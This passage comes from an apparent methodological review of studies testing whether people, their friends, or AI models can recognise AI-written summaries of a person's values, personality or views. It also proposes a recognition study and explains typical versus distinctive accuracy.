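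The delay before choosing may also have mattered. Wyman and Vyse's students chose after three weeks, while Carlson's volunteers typically waited eight to ten. A student who remembers strongly agreeing that she is tidy can look for the summary that calls her organised, without any insight into her own character. Relying on memory in this way would be much harder with 480 CPI items and a two-month gap.

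Currey argues that people recognise a report when it repeats their answers to the questionnaire. For example, he says that someone who reports being confident at parties will expect to score highly on being outgoing. This fits the pattern, including Sundberg's experiment, in which people also failed to recognise their real results. The NEO's five dimensions stay fairly close to its questions, while some of the CPI's scales combine answers to questions with no obvious connection. If Currey is right, the recognition rate depends on how much the answers are processed to produce the text. People would then find it hardest to recognise profiles from which they could learn something new about themselves, even when those profiles are correct.

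Researchers could test the first of these explanations by showing half the participants their CPI scores as a graph and the other half the same kind of scores as prose. They could test the effect of memory by varying the delay. Currey's explanation is harder to test because a report that repeats less of the questionnaire usually differs in other ways too.

Currey thinks all this makes self-recognition useless as a test of astrology, because he believes a birth chart reveals potential that a 19-year-old may not yet have noticed. Anyone who claims to know people better than they know themselves can make the same argument, and a recognition task cannot refute it. A summary of someone's views, however, is only supposed to repeat what the person said in fewer words. If the person can't recognise their own views in it, that counts against the summary in a way that it would not count against a theory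 of their hidden character.

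## Can people recognise what an AI has written about their values and preferences?

In early 2024, 23 pupils at a middle school in Connecticut each read two short profiles written by the AI model GPT-4 and tried to pick the one that described how they liked to learn. Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi describe this early recognition task in *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts*. They mainly wanted to know whether GPT-4 could rewrite science texts to suit each pupil, and they used the recognition task to check the profiles that GPT-4 used for the rewriting.

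### A profile built on four choices

The pupils, aged 11 to 13, read four pairs of paragraphs on topics such as the water cycle and photosynthesis, and picked the paragraph they preferred from each pair. GPT-4 had written the paragraphs in each pair to cover the same content for opposite learning styles. In one pair, for example, only one paragraph used imagery. From only these four choices, GPT-4 wrote a profile meant to fit the pupil and an opposite one. The software showed the pupil both profiles side by side in random order and asked which better described their learning preferences.

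Fourteen of the 23 pupils (61%) picked the true profile, which does not differ significantly from guessing (p = .405). The confidence interval runs from 41% to 78%, so the pupils may have been guessing, or they may have done almost as well as Wyman and Vyse's students did with their personality summaries. A significant result would have required at least 17 correct choices, which a group of 23 would reach only 44% of the time even if the true rate were 70%.

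Thin source material limits the recognition rate even for people who know themselves perfectly. Suppose that each of the four choices matches the pupil's lasting preference with probability *q*. Otherwise the pupil has picked a paragraph for some passing reason, such as an easier first sentence, and the profile gets that preference wrong. If the pupil then chooses the profile that is right about more of the four preferences, and guesses when they tie at two each, the recognition rate is

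*q*⁴ + 4*q*³(1 − *q*) + ½ · 6*q*²(1 − *q*)² = *q*²(3 − 2*q*).

If *q* is 75%, the rate is 84%, and if *q* is 60%, the rate is 65%. The observed rate of 61% corresponds to a *q* of about 57%. So unreliable choices alone could explain the pupils' result, without any fault in GPT-4's writing or in the pupils' knowledge of themselves.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the task just before the choice may have influenced it. Each pupil compared two generic science texts with versions that GPT-4 had rewritten to follow the pupil's true profile (12 pupils) or the opposite profile (11 pupils). Nine of the 12 (75%) then picked their true profile, compared with 5 of the 11 (45%), a difference with a one-sided p-value of .074. A pupil who has just read two vivid texts may find a profile that mentions imagery familiar, whether or not it is the true one.

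The p-value overstates the evidence for this carry-over, because the test relies on an approximation that works poorly in such small groups. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, gives a p-value of about .15. But if there was carry-over, it pushed the two groups in opposite directions, so neither 75% nor 45% is an unbiased estimate of recognition. GPT-4 had written both profiles before the pupils saw the rewritten texts, so the researchers could have asked about the profiles first.

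### A month of messages to "Day"

Yun, Su and Wang gave their AI far more material. For *AI and My Values*, they recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional contacts. The participants messaged a chatbot called Day, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed Day to behave like a human friend and did not mention values in the instructions. On average, people sent it 159 messages over 24 days.

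The participants also filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire. It contains 57 short descriptions of people, such as "It is important to her to be wealthy", and respondents rate how similar each person is to them. The answers produce scores on 19 values, including achievement, tradition and care for nature. Yun and colleagues call the whole procedure the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT), and other researchers can reuse it with a different chatbot or questionnaire.

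In an interview after the month of chatting, each participant read AI-written answers to five questions. Everybody got the same two questions about what responsibility the wealthy have to society and whether strong communities or individual freedom matter more. The other three were questions the participant would ask a potential friend, such as how they make up with someone they have wronged. For each question, Google's model Gemini wrote four answers, each as a different persona. Participants rated the unlabelled answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

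| Persona | What Gemini worked from | Wealth | Community | Personal questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-based | Notes on the participant from the chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 77% |
| Survey-based | The participant's 19 value scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 | 73% |
| Random | 19 random value scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 51% |
| Opposite | The reverse of the chat-based persona | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 35% |

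The percentages are rescaled average ratings. Yun and colleagues subtract 1 from the average and divide by 5, so a rating of 1 becomes 0% and a rating of 6 becomes 100%. The 77% for the chat-based answers means that their average rating was just under 5, which stands for "like me". It is not the share of people who picked those answers out, because nobody had to choose.

The most informative comparison in the table is between the survey-based and random personas. In both cases Gemini received 19 numbers and no personal details, but only the survey-based numbers came from the participant. The gap of 22 points therefore shows that the participants' own values made the answers more acceptable to them. The gap is too large to be due to chance. On the wealth question alone, the difference of 1.3 points is about three times its standard error. The chat-based persona's lead of 4 points over the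 survey-based one could easily be due to chance.

### Why random values are not another person's values

A stranger's persona would probably have been harder to reject than the random one. For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), 959 people from a nationally representative American sample took the same questionnaire. Many of their profiles were so similar that the researchers chose 152 that differed as much as possible for their tests. Random scores don't reflect what people have in common, so they can produce a set of priorities that hardly anyone holds.

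One published example shows the problem. When asked about community and freedom, the random persona supported a stable society mainly because it would let the speaker relax and have fun. The participant rated this answer 2 out of 6, and many other people might have done the same. The gap might have been much smaller than 22 points if Gemini had worked from the scores of a different participant who was young and internationally minded and had similar friends.

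The opposite persona was even easier to identify. In the same example, its answer included the phrase "I would posit", while the other three answers began with "Hmm" or "Honestly". A participant could reject it for sounding too formal, without considering what it said. One participant complained that his opposite made him seem dumb, because he took it to imply that he disliked smart things. Participants generally found the opposite easy to identify, but they may have relied on its style or its unflattering content.

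The high ratings for the chat-based answers are hard to interpret because nobody in the experiment rated a persona made for somebody else. Without that comparison, it is impossible to say how much of the 77% depends on the answers being about the right person. In another published example, the chat-based persona said that wealth is a tool for living well and that rich people should use it to help others. The participant gave a 6 to both this answer and the survey-based one, which said much the same. Plenty of people in their twenties would probably have agreed with both.

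### "6 and 6"

One participant, a doctoral student in educational technology, gave 6 out of 6 to both the matching answer and its opposite. When he found out, he explained that "they're not contradictory". The answers had brought out different sides of the question, and he agreed with both. Another participant rated both answers highly on a question about good and evil because he was less interested in which side people took than in what they associated with the question.

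The opposite an AI writes may thus be compatible with the original. Somebody can value a close community and also want to be left alone by it. This limits what a forced choice can show. If the doctoral student had been allowed only one answer, he might have picked almost at random, and a researcher would have recorded a success or a failure. Neither would have been a fair description, because his ratings show that he thought both answers fitted him equally well. Researchers would also miss this if they looked only at the average rating for people's own texts, which his 6 for the matching answer raises.

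Participants can also recognise an answer by its wording or by personal details. A student of Korean literature recognised "the exact words" that she used, and the AI's way of saying things, in the chat-based answers. Another participant noticed that the AI had mentioned national parks and her fear of heights, which made its answer feel personal. A researcher would try to remove such giveaways from a summary of views, because an AI can repeat a participant's phrases and still misunderstand what she meant.

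Yun and colleagues deliberately let "like me" cover both the position and the style of an answer, because people in their pilot tests judged the two together. They used the interviews to try to separate them. Style was the most common subject of the participants' comments, with thirty remarks. The survey-based persona is again useful here because Gemini had not seen the chats when it wrote those answers, so participants could not have recognised their own phrases in them.

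The literature student also seems to have given full marks to a wrong answer. One of her questions for a potential friend was about their Myers-Briggs type, a popular four-letter personality label whose first letter stands for introvert or extravert. The chat-based persona answered INFJ, an introverted type, and the published rating for this answer is 6. In the interview she said she is an extravert, but that the guess was fair because Day knew her only from a chatroom. If she gave the rating, she was judging how reasonable or familiar the answer was, as well as whether it was true.

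### The comparisons of value charts

In the last part of the interview, participants compared charts of the 19 values. Gemini had answered all 57 items of the questionnaire as if it were the participant, using only the chats. This produced an AI chart to set beside the chart from the participant's own answers. Participants then made three choices without knowing which chart was which:

- their survey chart or its opposite
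- the AI's chart or its opposite
- their survey chart or the AI's chart

Yun and colleagues do not report the results of the two comparisons with opposites. Even perfect results would have shown little, though, because of how the opposites were made. Each value's score on the chart is its distance from the person's average rating, so a value at +2 is much more important to them than most. The opposite chart turns +2 into −2, and does the same for every other value. Let *tᵢ* be the participant's true score on value *i* and *cᵢ* the score on the chart. If people choose the chart with the smaller sum of squared errors, they will prefer the original whenever

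Σ(*tᵢ* − *cᵢ*)² < Σ(*tᵢ* + *cᵢ*)², which simplifies to Σ*tᵢcᵢ* > 0.

Any chart with even a weak positive correlation to a person's actual values therefore beats its opposite. Suppose an AI ignored the chats and drew the same chart for everyone, with caring for friends near the top and owning expensive things near the bottom. Most people's values probably lean that way, so most people would choose this chart over its opposite. Participants could then pass the test with a chart that contained nothing specific to them.

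The AI's answers to the questionnaire suggest that this is a real concern. They matched the participant's own answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. But two random answers spread evenly over a six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, so Yun and colleagues also calculated weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two sets of ratings agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

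For the value of forming one's own opinions, 75% of the AI's answers were within one point, but kappa was only 0.01. This is probably because nearly all the participants rated this value highly and the AI did the same for everybody, so its answers were close to each person's without distinguishing between them. Kappa averaged about 0.25 over the 19 values and was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). The AI had learnt something about how the participants differed, but much less than the 64% suggests.

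### Survey against AI

In the third comparison, 15 of the 20 participants (75%, confidence interval 53% to 89%) said that their survey chart represented their values better than the AI's. This is evidence about which method describes people better, but it is not a recognition rate, because both charts were about the participant. People should have split about evenly if both charts had been perfect or if both had been useless.

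The survey also had an advantage because its chart came directly from the participants' answers to the questions that define the 19 values, while the AI had to infer those answers from a month of casual conversation. Some of the people who preferred the survey chart blamed the AI's limited knowledge of them. The literature student said she had shown Day only small parts of herself.

More surprisingly, five people preferred the AI's chart. One had misread several survey questions and found that the AI had interpreted them correctly. Another said their own answers reflected a Korean habit of choosing the middle of the scale, and thought the AI's bolder answers were closer to the truth. So a person's own questionnaire is not a perfect standard for judging an AI's summary, since it also reflects misreadings and answering habits.

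Some participants changed their minds after seeing how the AI had reached its answers. The doctoral student had rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6 in importance, but the AI gave it a 2 because he never talked about it. When he read this explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The AI had mistaken his silence for indifference, and its fluent explanation made him doubt his own answer. The people in the Swedish park similarly defended opinions they had not expressed.

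A recognition task should keep the AI's explanations hidden until people have chosen, as Yun and colleagues did with the charts. If participants had read the explanations first, their choices would have depended partly on how persuasive the AI was.

### Other blind comparisons

In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, people ranked unlabelled replies to workplace situations. They generally preferred replies based on the AI's profile of their communication style to questionnaire-based and generic ones, but this preference varied a good deal between people and situations.

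This result is weaker evidence about the profile than it seems, because the AI's version also included examples of the participant's actual behaviour, which the questionnaire version lacked, and those examples may have made the difference. Participants had also just reviewed the profile and the evidence for it, so carry-over is a possible problem, as it was in Connecticut. None of the replies came from a colleague's profile. The AI also consistently rated people too high on socially desirable traits. This is a concern for summaries of views, because profiles that flatter everyone in the same way are more pleasant to read and harder to tell apart.

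Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, avoided some of these problems by asking people for their own view first. Their 18 participants supplied chat logs from different relationships, such as with friends, family and an advisor, and an AI inferred which values they expressed in each. Before seeing the results, the participants recorded how they thought their values differed between the relationships. Their reports matched the AI's inferences significantly more often than chance (odds ratio 1.78). If guessing would be right half the time, that means they were right about 64% of the time.

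Participants committed themselves beforehand, so the AI could not talk them into agreeing. But the comparison was between one person's relationships, so it does not test whether the AI can tell two people apart. It also gives reason to doubt that a person has a single correct summary. A woman who argues with her colleagues and defers to her mother may not recognise herself in a summary of her work chats, even if it accurately describes how she behaves at work.

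### The missing test

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study in which people try to pick an AI's summary of their own moral or political views from summaries of other participants' views, or rate their own summary and a stranger's without knowing which is which. The closest is the Deezer experiment, in which participants rated descriptions of their own musical taste and of strangers' tastes. But people may recognise the music they play every day more easily than their opinions on a policy they have discussed once.

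Researchers already produce AI-written summaries that a recognition task could use. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), an AI summarised each participant's political opinion, and participants answered the question "Does this capture your view well enough?" Anyone who said no could edit the summary. For *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 condensed the answers of a simulated version of each participant into a few sentences per topic. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) trains a model to write profiles that can be told apart from other users' profiles, but another model, not a person, tells them apart.

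People might not recognise an AI's summary of their own views. *Who are you?* (2026) cites 19 studies of "digital twins", AI models that imitate a particular person, here using more than 500 of that person's survey answers. The twins' responses had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the person's own, and were only modestly better than those of a model given no information about the individual. Summarising is easier than imitating because it only requires reporting what someone said, not predicting what they would say. Still, a model given a lot of information about a person can evidently produce something that mostly describes the group.

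The missing study could have an AI interview 704 people for ten minutes each about one issue, such as whether companies should have to test powerful AI models before releasing them. Everyone would get the same main questions and fill in a short questionnaire about the issue. They would also say how strong their opinions on it are compared with those on other policy topics, a question Anthis and colleagues asked their participants. This would show whether people with weak opinions are worse at recognising their summaries. One model would then write a 50-word summary of each interview, leaving out jobs, other biographical details and memorable phrases.

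Two weeks later, each participant does one of four tasks, assigned at random:

| Task | People | What they see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among random people | 176 | The summaries of four people grouped at random, including their own | To test whether a summary distinguishes its owner from the rest of the sample |
| Choice among similar people | 176 | The summaries of four people with similar questionnaire answers, including their own | To test whether it gets the details right |
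| Choice among corrected summaries | 176 | As in the random groups, but every owner has corrected their summary after the interview | To check that people can do the task when the summaries are good |
| Yes or no | 176 | Their own summary and a stranger's, one at a time | To compare recognition with the usual question |

In the four-summary task, participants answer "Which describes you best?" and then rate all four summaries. With 44 groups of four for each task, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recognition rates of 60% and 45%.

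The corrected summaries provide the known good descriptions that Carlson's experiment lacked. But people may remember the text they edited, so the model should rephrase the corrected version before the test, and someone should check that the rephrasing hasn't changed its meaning.

The yes-or-no task would use the question from *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, without telling people whose summary they are reading. Suppose 90% of people say yes to their own summary and 70% say yes to the stranger's. These rates give a d′ of about 0.76, which corresponds to a recognition rate of roughly 48% with four options. The researcher could compare this prediction with the recognition rate in the random groups.

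The missing study would be slightly smaller than the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues. Adding a recognition task to that experiment would have required only a second session of a few minutes per person. Researchers could then repeat the study with a moral question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, to see whether people recognise their moral convictions more easily than their opinions on policy.

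## Can friends or AI models do the matching instead?

If the radiographer fails to pick out her own summary, the researcher can't tell whether the AI summarised her views badly or she misjudged a good summary. A second matcher, who tries to link the same summary to her without her help, can help the researcher work out which happened. Carlson's astrologers did a similar job when they matched birth charts to personality profiles. For summaries of views, the obvious candidates are a friend of the participant and an AI model that has the interview transcript.

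Suppose a model reads each transcript and picks the matching summary from the same four options as the participant. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Participant picks own summary | Participant picks another |
|---|---|---|
| **Model picks the right summary** | The summary probably contains something specific to the participant, who accepts it. | The summary probably contains something specific, but the participant doesn't notice it or doesn't agree with it. |
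| **Model picks another** | The participant guessed luckily, or knows something that the transcript doesn't show. | The summary may contain nothing specific. |

Results from many participants are more useful than a single result, since someone who guesses is right a quarter of the time. Suppose the model links 80 of 100 summaries to the right people, and 48 of those 80 people (60%) pick their own summary. If only 5 of the other 20 (25%) do, participants are doing no better than guessing where the model fails, so those 20 summaries may contain nothing they can recognise. The model could also have missed details in the summaries, or the four people in a set could hold similar views. The researcher should look most closely at the 32 people who missed a summary that the model linked correctly. Their ratings and explanations may show whether they overlooked the details or rejected them.

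### Matching life stories to personality profiles

Nobody appears to have run this comparison on summaries of views, but AI models have done the matching with personality profiles. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) used 290 people's answers to questionnaires on six broad personality traits, trust, social anxiety and a few other characteristics. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's results into a profile of about 1,000 words, adding facts about their life from recorded conversations and a description of their appearance from webcam pictures. GPT-4.1 then played the person in the profile and answered the 24 questions of a life-story interview in about 8,000 words.

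In each trial, a matching model read one of these stories and chose the profile behind it from five options. The other four profiles belonged to random participants. Gemini 3 Flash had first deleted all biographical information from the profiles, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had checked that none was left, so the model couldn't match a story to a profile by a detail such as a childhood on a farm. Each story appeared with three different sets of profiles, which made 870 trials with a chance rate of 20%.

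Haiku was right 79.4% of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast 79.0% and Gemini 95.2%. Wigler and colleagues attribute Gemini's higher score to its role in editing the profiles. When editing, it may have kept the kinds of clue it uses when matching, even though it would not have remembered the profiles between requests. It may also be better at the task. Grok had no part in preparing the materials, so its result is the least open to bias from that source.

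The stories might also have repeated the questionnaire, which would make the matching trivial. Wigler and colleagues checked for this by comparing every sentence in the stories with all 60 items of the main questionnaire, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

*J* = (words that both sentences contain) / (different words in the two sentences together).

For example, the invented item "I often worry about little things" and the sentence "I often worry about small things" share five of the seven different words they contain, so *J* is 0.71. No sentence in the stories, which totalled 2.3 million words, scored above the cut-off of 0.7.

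This rules out copying but not paraphrase. "Small things keep me awake" expresses much the same worry but scores only 0.1. The check also compared the stories with the questionnaire, whereas the matchers compared them with the profiles. If GPT-4.1 carried a striking phrase over from a profile into a story, the phrase would have helped the matchers without showing up in the check. Other evidence suggests that the matchers relied mostly on content. Sentence length and word count had almost no relation to personality, while the vulnerability expressed in a story correlated at 0.74 with the person's emotionality score.

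By the conversion used earlier, 79% with five options corresponds to about 92% with two. This is well above the 80% of Wyman and Vyse's students who recognised their own personality summaries, but the models had a much easier task. They had 8,000 words that another model had written to fit one of the options, and the distractors were random. No participant or friend tried the same task, so nobody knows whether the 290 people would have recognised themselves.

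Real conversation is also far less revealing than these stories. Wigler and colleagues rated ten features, such as warmth and dominance, in the stories and in the participants' conversations, and the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of only 0.18. They count nine of the ten correlations as significant, but by their p-values only five meet the stricter threshold they set for testing ten at once. A model matching profiles to real conversations would probably do much worse than 79%.

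### What a model may be matching on

A model with a transcript can use clues unrelated to the person's views. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes how models link anonymous accounts to real people through their demographics, writing style, interests and chance disclosures, and includes an example that starts from a single interview transcript. The paper is about privacy, but the same ability would distort a matching test. A model might match a summary to the radiographer because the summary shares her habit of using long sentences, which wouldn't show that it captures her opinions.

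The model can also succeed by finding wording that the summary and the transcript share. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* avoids this by testing a profile on an item that wasn't used to write it. One model writes the profile from 15 items in a user's history, such as the papers an academic has written. A second model, the judge, uses the profile to rank the next item in that history against items from other users, and uses that item to rank the profile against other users' profiles.

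A researcher could do the same with interviews by writing the summary without the answer to one question, then testing whether a model can match the summary to that answer. Most summaries don't need to pass a test this hard. If the radiographer's opinion about small companies has little to do with her opinion about who should pay, a summary can report the first accurately and give no clue to the second. The model could then fail because the two opinions are barely related, even if the summary is faithful.

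AI judges have some of the same weaknesses as human readers. When a model is trained to write profiles that a judge scores highly, it soon starts padding them with broadly relevant boilerplate, which makes almost any item look plausible. This resembles the Barnum effect, and the training method counters it by penalising long profiles. The judge also favours items near the top of a list, so it ranks them in several random orders. Profiles of random users are often too easy to rule out, so an improved version of the method uses profiles of similar users as distractors.

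A model needs the same precautions as a human participant, including a control condition. The researcher can give it the same four summaries with the transcript of someone none of them describes. If it still picks the radiographer's summary half the time, its success with her transcript is much weaker evidence that the summary fits her.

### Can friends tell who is who?

Friends don't need a transcript, because they already know the person. *Who are you?* tests them in the Personal Imitation Game. Three people who know one another join a text chat. One, the interrogator, must work out which of the other two is a particular friend and which is pretending to be that friend. They chat for up to ten minutes on a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the topic.

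Ten groups of three played 30 rounds in total, and the interrogators were right in 17 of them (57%, confidence interval 39% to 73%). This does not differ significantly from guessing (p = .58), though the interrogators were 80% confident on average. Being close didn't clearly help, perhaps because a close friend is also better at impersonation. The group with the strongest ties got all three rounds wrong, while the two next closest groups got all of theirs right.

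This contest is harder than choosing a summary because one player is trying to deceive the interrogator. The cues that people used are more relevant to summaries. In interviews after the game, most groups mentioned word choice, habits such as spelling and emoji, and signs of being conscientious or outgoing. They rarely mentioned values or preferences, partly because topics such as a baby elephant on a roof gave them little reason to discuss politics. But a 50-word summary written by a model removes the person's spelling, emoji and most of their vocabulary, so a friend would have to rely on the values that these players rarely mentioned.

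*Who are you?* also describes an AI impersonator that its lead author built of himself. The impersonator ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was already out of date when the results appeared, and drew on his autobiography, personality scores, notes on his writing style and ten years of messages. Twenty of his friends played without being told that an AI was involved.

| Who the interrogator compared | Result | Confidence interval | p-value |
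|---|---|---|---|
| The AI and a friend, both imitating the author | Chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds | 40% to 89% | .34 |
| The author and the AI | Chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds | 43% to 82% | .26 |

Neither rate is distinguishable from chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI imitates the author better than his friends do, or that his friends can tell the AI from him. If interrogators really were right 65% of the time, an experiment with 20 rounds would give a significant result only about a quarter of the time. The researchers would need about 85 rounds for 80% power. The second comparison also put the author at a disadvantage because he had to keep up two chats at once, but the interrogators had already seen the AI's messages in an earlier round.

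Friends who noticed something wrong often said that the AI overdid the author's style. It used too many emojis, and it wrote "let's gooooo" near the start of a chat, though he usually saves it for the end. One friend called the other player incompetent and grew suspicious on getting no retort, because the author would have pushed back. This kind of knowledge comes from years of dealing with someone, and a model can't get it from a ten-minute interview.

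### Acquaintances against strangers

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, tested whether people who know someone are better than strangers at recognising that person's answers. They used the private messages that one volunteer had sent and received over about ten years. The volunteer answered 60 questions, half of them everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences, and five AI systems tried to answer as the volunteer would. All five used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but learnt from the messages in different ways. Seven acquaintances and five strangers then ranked the volunteer's answer and the five AI answers to each question by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. The acquaintances had each been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, while the strangers had only a basic profile covering work, education and demographics.

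The acquaintances ranked the real answer first more often than any imitation, and significantly preferred it to the best imitation (p = .006). The strangers, who served as a kind of control group, significantly preferred one of the imitations to the real answer, so the acquaintances must have used their knowledge of the volunteer.

One published example suggests what the strangers liked. When asked about big and small cities, the volunteer answered "Big cities" and gave a reason. The system that the strangers preferred overall generated an answer that favoured big cities but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. Barnum sketches contain similar two-sided statements, which are hard to rule out for somebody you have never met.

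The p-values overstate the certainty of these results because they are calculated as if hundreds of rankings by a handful of people were independent. The study also had only one volunteer. Still, the imitations failed differently on the two kinds of question. Systems that adjusted the model itself to the messages were better at everyday chat, where tone matters most, while systems that looked up relevant old messages contributed more on opinions. Guo and colleagues conclude that style and opinions need different methods, which is another reason to test a summary's content separately from its style.

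Friendship alone may not be enough to do the matching well. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people chatted for three minutes with either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person, then said which it was. They accepted the best imitation as human 44% of the time and the real person only 71% of the time. By the formula for yes-or-no answers, these rates give a d′ of about 0.68, which would mean about 68% correct if people had to choose between the two. People who often texted the person were better at telling the two apart, while siblings and close friends who rarely did so struggled.

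A friend's usefulness as a matcher probably depends on what the friend and the participant talk about. The radiographer's oldest friend may know how she treats nervous patients but not who she thinks should pay for AI tests. A researcher who uses friends as matchers should first ask them how often they have discussed the issue with the participant.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is a useful contrast because his views were public. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on his writings, asked him and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and showed people his answer to each question mixed with four from the model. Twenty-five experts on his work picked his answer 51% of the time, against a chance rate of 20%. Readers of a philosophy blog did nearly as well at 48%, while ordinary participants were close to chance. Knowing someone's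 views clearly helps, but even the experts fell far short of the 80% the researchers had expected. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

### Who decides what the person thinks?

Even though the experts preferred the model's answers, those answers were not Dennett's views. Friends and models can't settle what a person believes, however well they match texts to people. Even research that rates models highly measures their accuracy against what people say about themselves. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, AI models can judge someone's personality from a few words at least as accurately as the people closest to them. The study behind this claim, *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), found a correlation of about 0.42 between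 the models' scores and people's descriptions of themselves.

The table compares the three kinds of matcher for a summary of views.

| Matcher | Knows best | May not know | May be misled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | What they think now | Exactly what they said in the interview | Flattery, remembered phrases |
| A friend | How the person talks and behaves | Views they have never discussed | Tone, the person's reputation |
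| A model with the transcript | What the person said | What they left out or have since reconsidered | Writing style, chance facts, shared wording |

Models are by far the cheapest matchers. A researcher could have a model match every summary in the 704-person study against several sets of distractors before inviting any participants back. Summaries that the model can't link to their interviews would be worth checking first for missing detail. Friends are harder to recruit and can judge only one or two people each, so they make more sense in a smaller test of whether an AI speaks as the person would. For example, if the AI will argue on the radiographer's behalf in a discussion, a friend may notice that it gives in too easily.

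The matchers will sometimes disagree. Suppose the radiographer's summary says that small companies should face the same test as large ones, and the model easily matches it to her interview. She prefers the version with a lighter test for small companies. Her friend agrees, because the radiographer often complains about paperwork at small clinics. The transcript doesn't show whether she had small clinics in mind during the interview.

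Her answer should count most, because the summary is supposed to represent her. But she can be wrong about her own views in the short term, like the people in the Swedish park who defended the opposite of what they had marked. The researcher can therefore show her the relevant sentence from the interview and ask which version she stands by. It is better to leave out the AI's interpretation, since the doctoral student who read one began to doubt his own answer. If she still chooses the lighter test, the summary needs changing.

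## What does a recognition rate show about how individual a summary is?

A summary has typical accuracy when it is right about what a person has in common with most people, and distinctive accuracy when it is right about how that person differs from them. Both make the person more likely to endorse the summary, but the recognition rate depends mainly on distinctive accuracy, because views that everybody shares can't help anyone choose between two texts.

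*A More Complete Picture of Personality* (Borkenau and Leising, 2016) explains the difference with an imaginary man called Tim. On scales from 0 to 9, Tim scores 5 for laziness (the average person scores 3), 7 for self-assurance (average 6) and 7 for friendliness (average 8). He is therefore 2 points lazier than average, 1 point more self-assured and 1 point less friendly.

Suppose somebody who has never met Tim describes him using the average scores. Across the three traits, this description correlates at 0.92 with Tim's real scores, although it contains no information about him. It correctly implies that he is more friendly than lazy, as most people are. Borkenau and Leising conclude that most of the agreement between any two personality profiles probably comes from such differences between the traits' averages. The average profile is also flattering, since people tend to describe themselves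 and their acquaintances favorably. An AI that compliments everybody can therefore achieve typical accuracy without learning anything about anyone.

### Why describing the average person works so well

In the early 1950s, psychologists often measured "understanding of others" by having a judge fill in a questionnaire as they thought another person had done, then adding up the errors. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that became a journal article the next year, showed that this score mixes four abilities. If *x* is the person's real answer to an item and *y* is the judge's prediction, the error is

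*y* − *x* = (ȳ − x̄) + [(ȳₒ − ȳ) − (x̄ₒ − x̄)] + [(ȳᵢ − ȳ) − (x̄ᵢ − x̄)] + (*y*′ − *x*′).

A bar means an average. A bar alone covers all people and items, the subscript *o* limits it to one person's answers, and the subscript *i* limits it to everyone's answers to one item. The last bracket contains whatever remains of the prediction and the answer once these averages are taken out. In order, the four terms depend on whether the judge

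- uses the same part of the scale as people in general
- knows whether this person tends to give higher answers than others
- knows which items get higher answers from people in general (typical accuracy)
- knows on which items this person departs from the usual pattern (distinctive accuracy)

Cronbach also showed that trying to describe people as individuals can make predictions worse. Take a teacher who guesses pupils' IQs and gets the class average right. The average squared error is

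σ*y*² + σ*x*² − 2*r*σ*x*σ*y*,

where σ*x* is the standard deviation of the real scores, σ*y* that of the guesses, and *r* the correlation between them. Suppose that σ*x* is 16 points and *r* is 0.4. If the teacher spreads the guesses as widely as the real scores, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 17.5 points. A teacher who calls every pupil average has a typical error of only 16. The best policy is to set σ*y* to *r*σ*x*, or 6.4 points, which brings the error down to 14.7. Weak knowledge of individuals helps only if the judge stays close to the average. Training an AI to minimise errors about people it barely knows will push its summaries in the same direction.

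Psychologists now often separate the two kinds of accuracy with the social accuracy model, which Jeremy Biesanz published in 2010. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, give its basic regression, which in slightly simplified notation is

*Y*ₚₜᵢ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*M*ᵢ + *β*₂(*X*ₜᵢ − *M*ᵢ) + *e*ₚₜᵢ.

*Y*ₚₜᵢ is the rating that perceiver *p* gives target *t* on item *i*, such as "is talkative". *M*ᵢ is the average of everyone's self-ratings on that item, and *X*ₜᵢ is the target's self-rating. The slope *β*₁ shows how closely the perceiver's ratings follow the average self-ratings, and *β*₂ shows how closely they follow the target's departures from those averages. The constant *β*₀ sets the general level, and *e*ₚₜᵢ is the error.

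The accuracy of first impressions is almost entirely typical accuracy. In *Accurate First Impressions Leave a Lasting Impression* (Human, Sandstrom and colleagues, 2012), 113 students met classmates one at a time for two or three minutes and then rated their personalities. The typical slope was 0.90 and the distinctive slope was 0.10. If a student rated herself two points more talkative than average, her new acquaintances rated her only 0.2 points higher than they would have rated an average student. The raters' own unusual traits influenced their ratings just as much as the unusual traits of the classmate they were rating. Even so, the more accurately students had seen a classmate's distinctive traits, the more they liked that classmate at the end of the semester.

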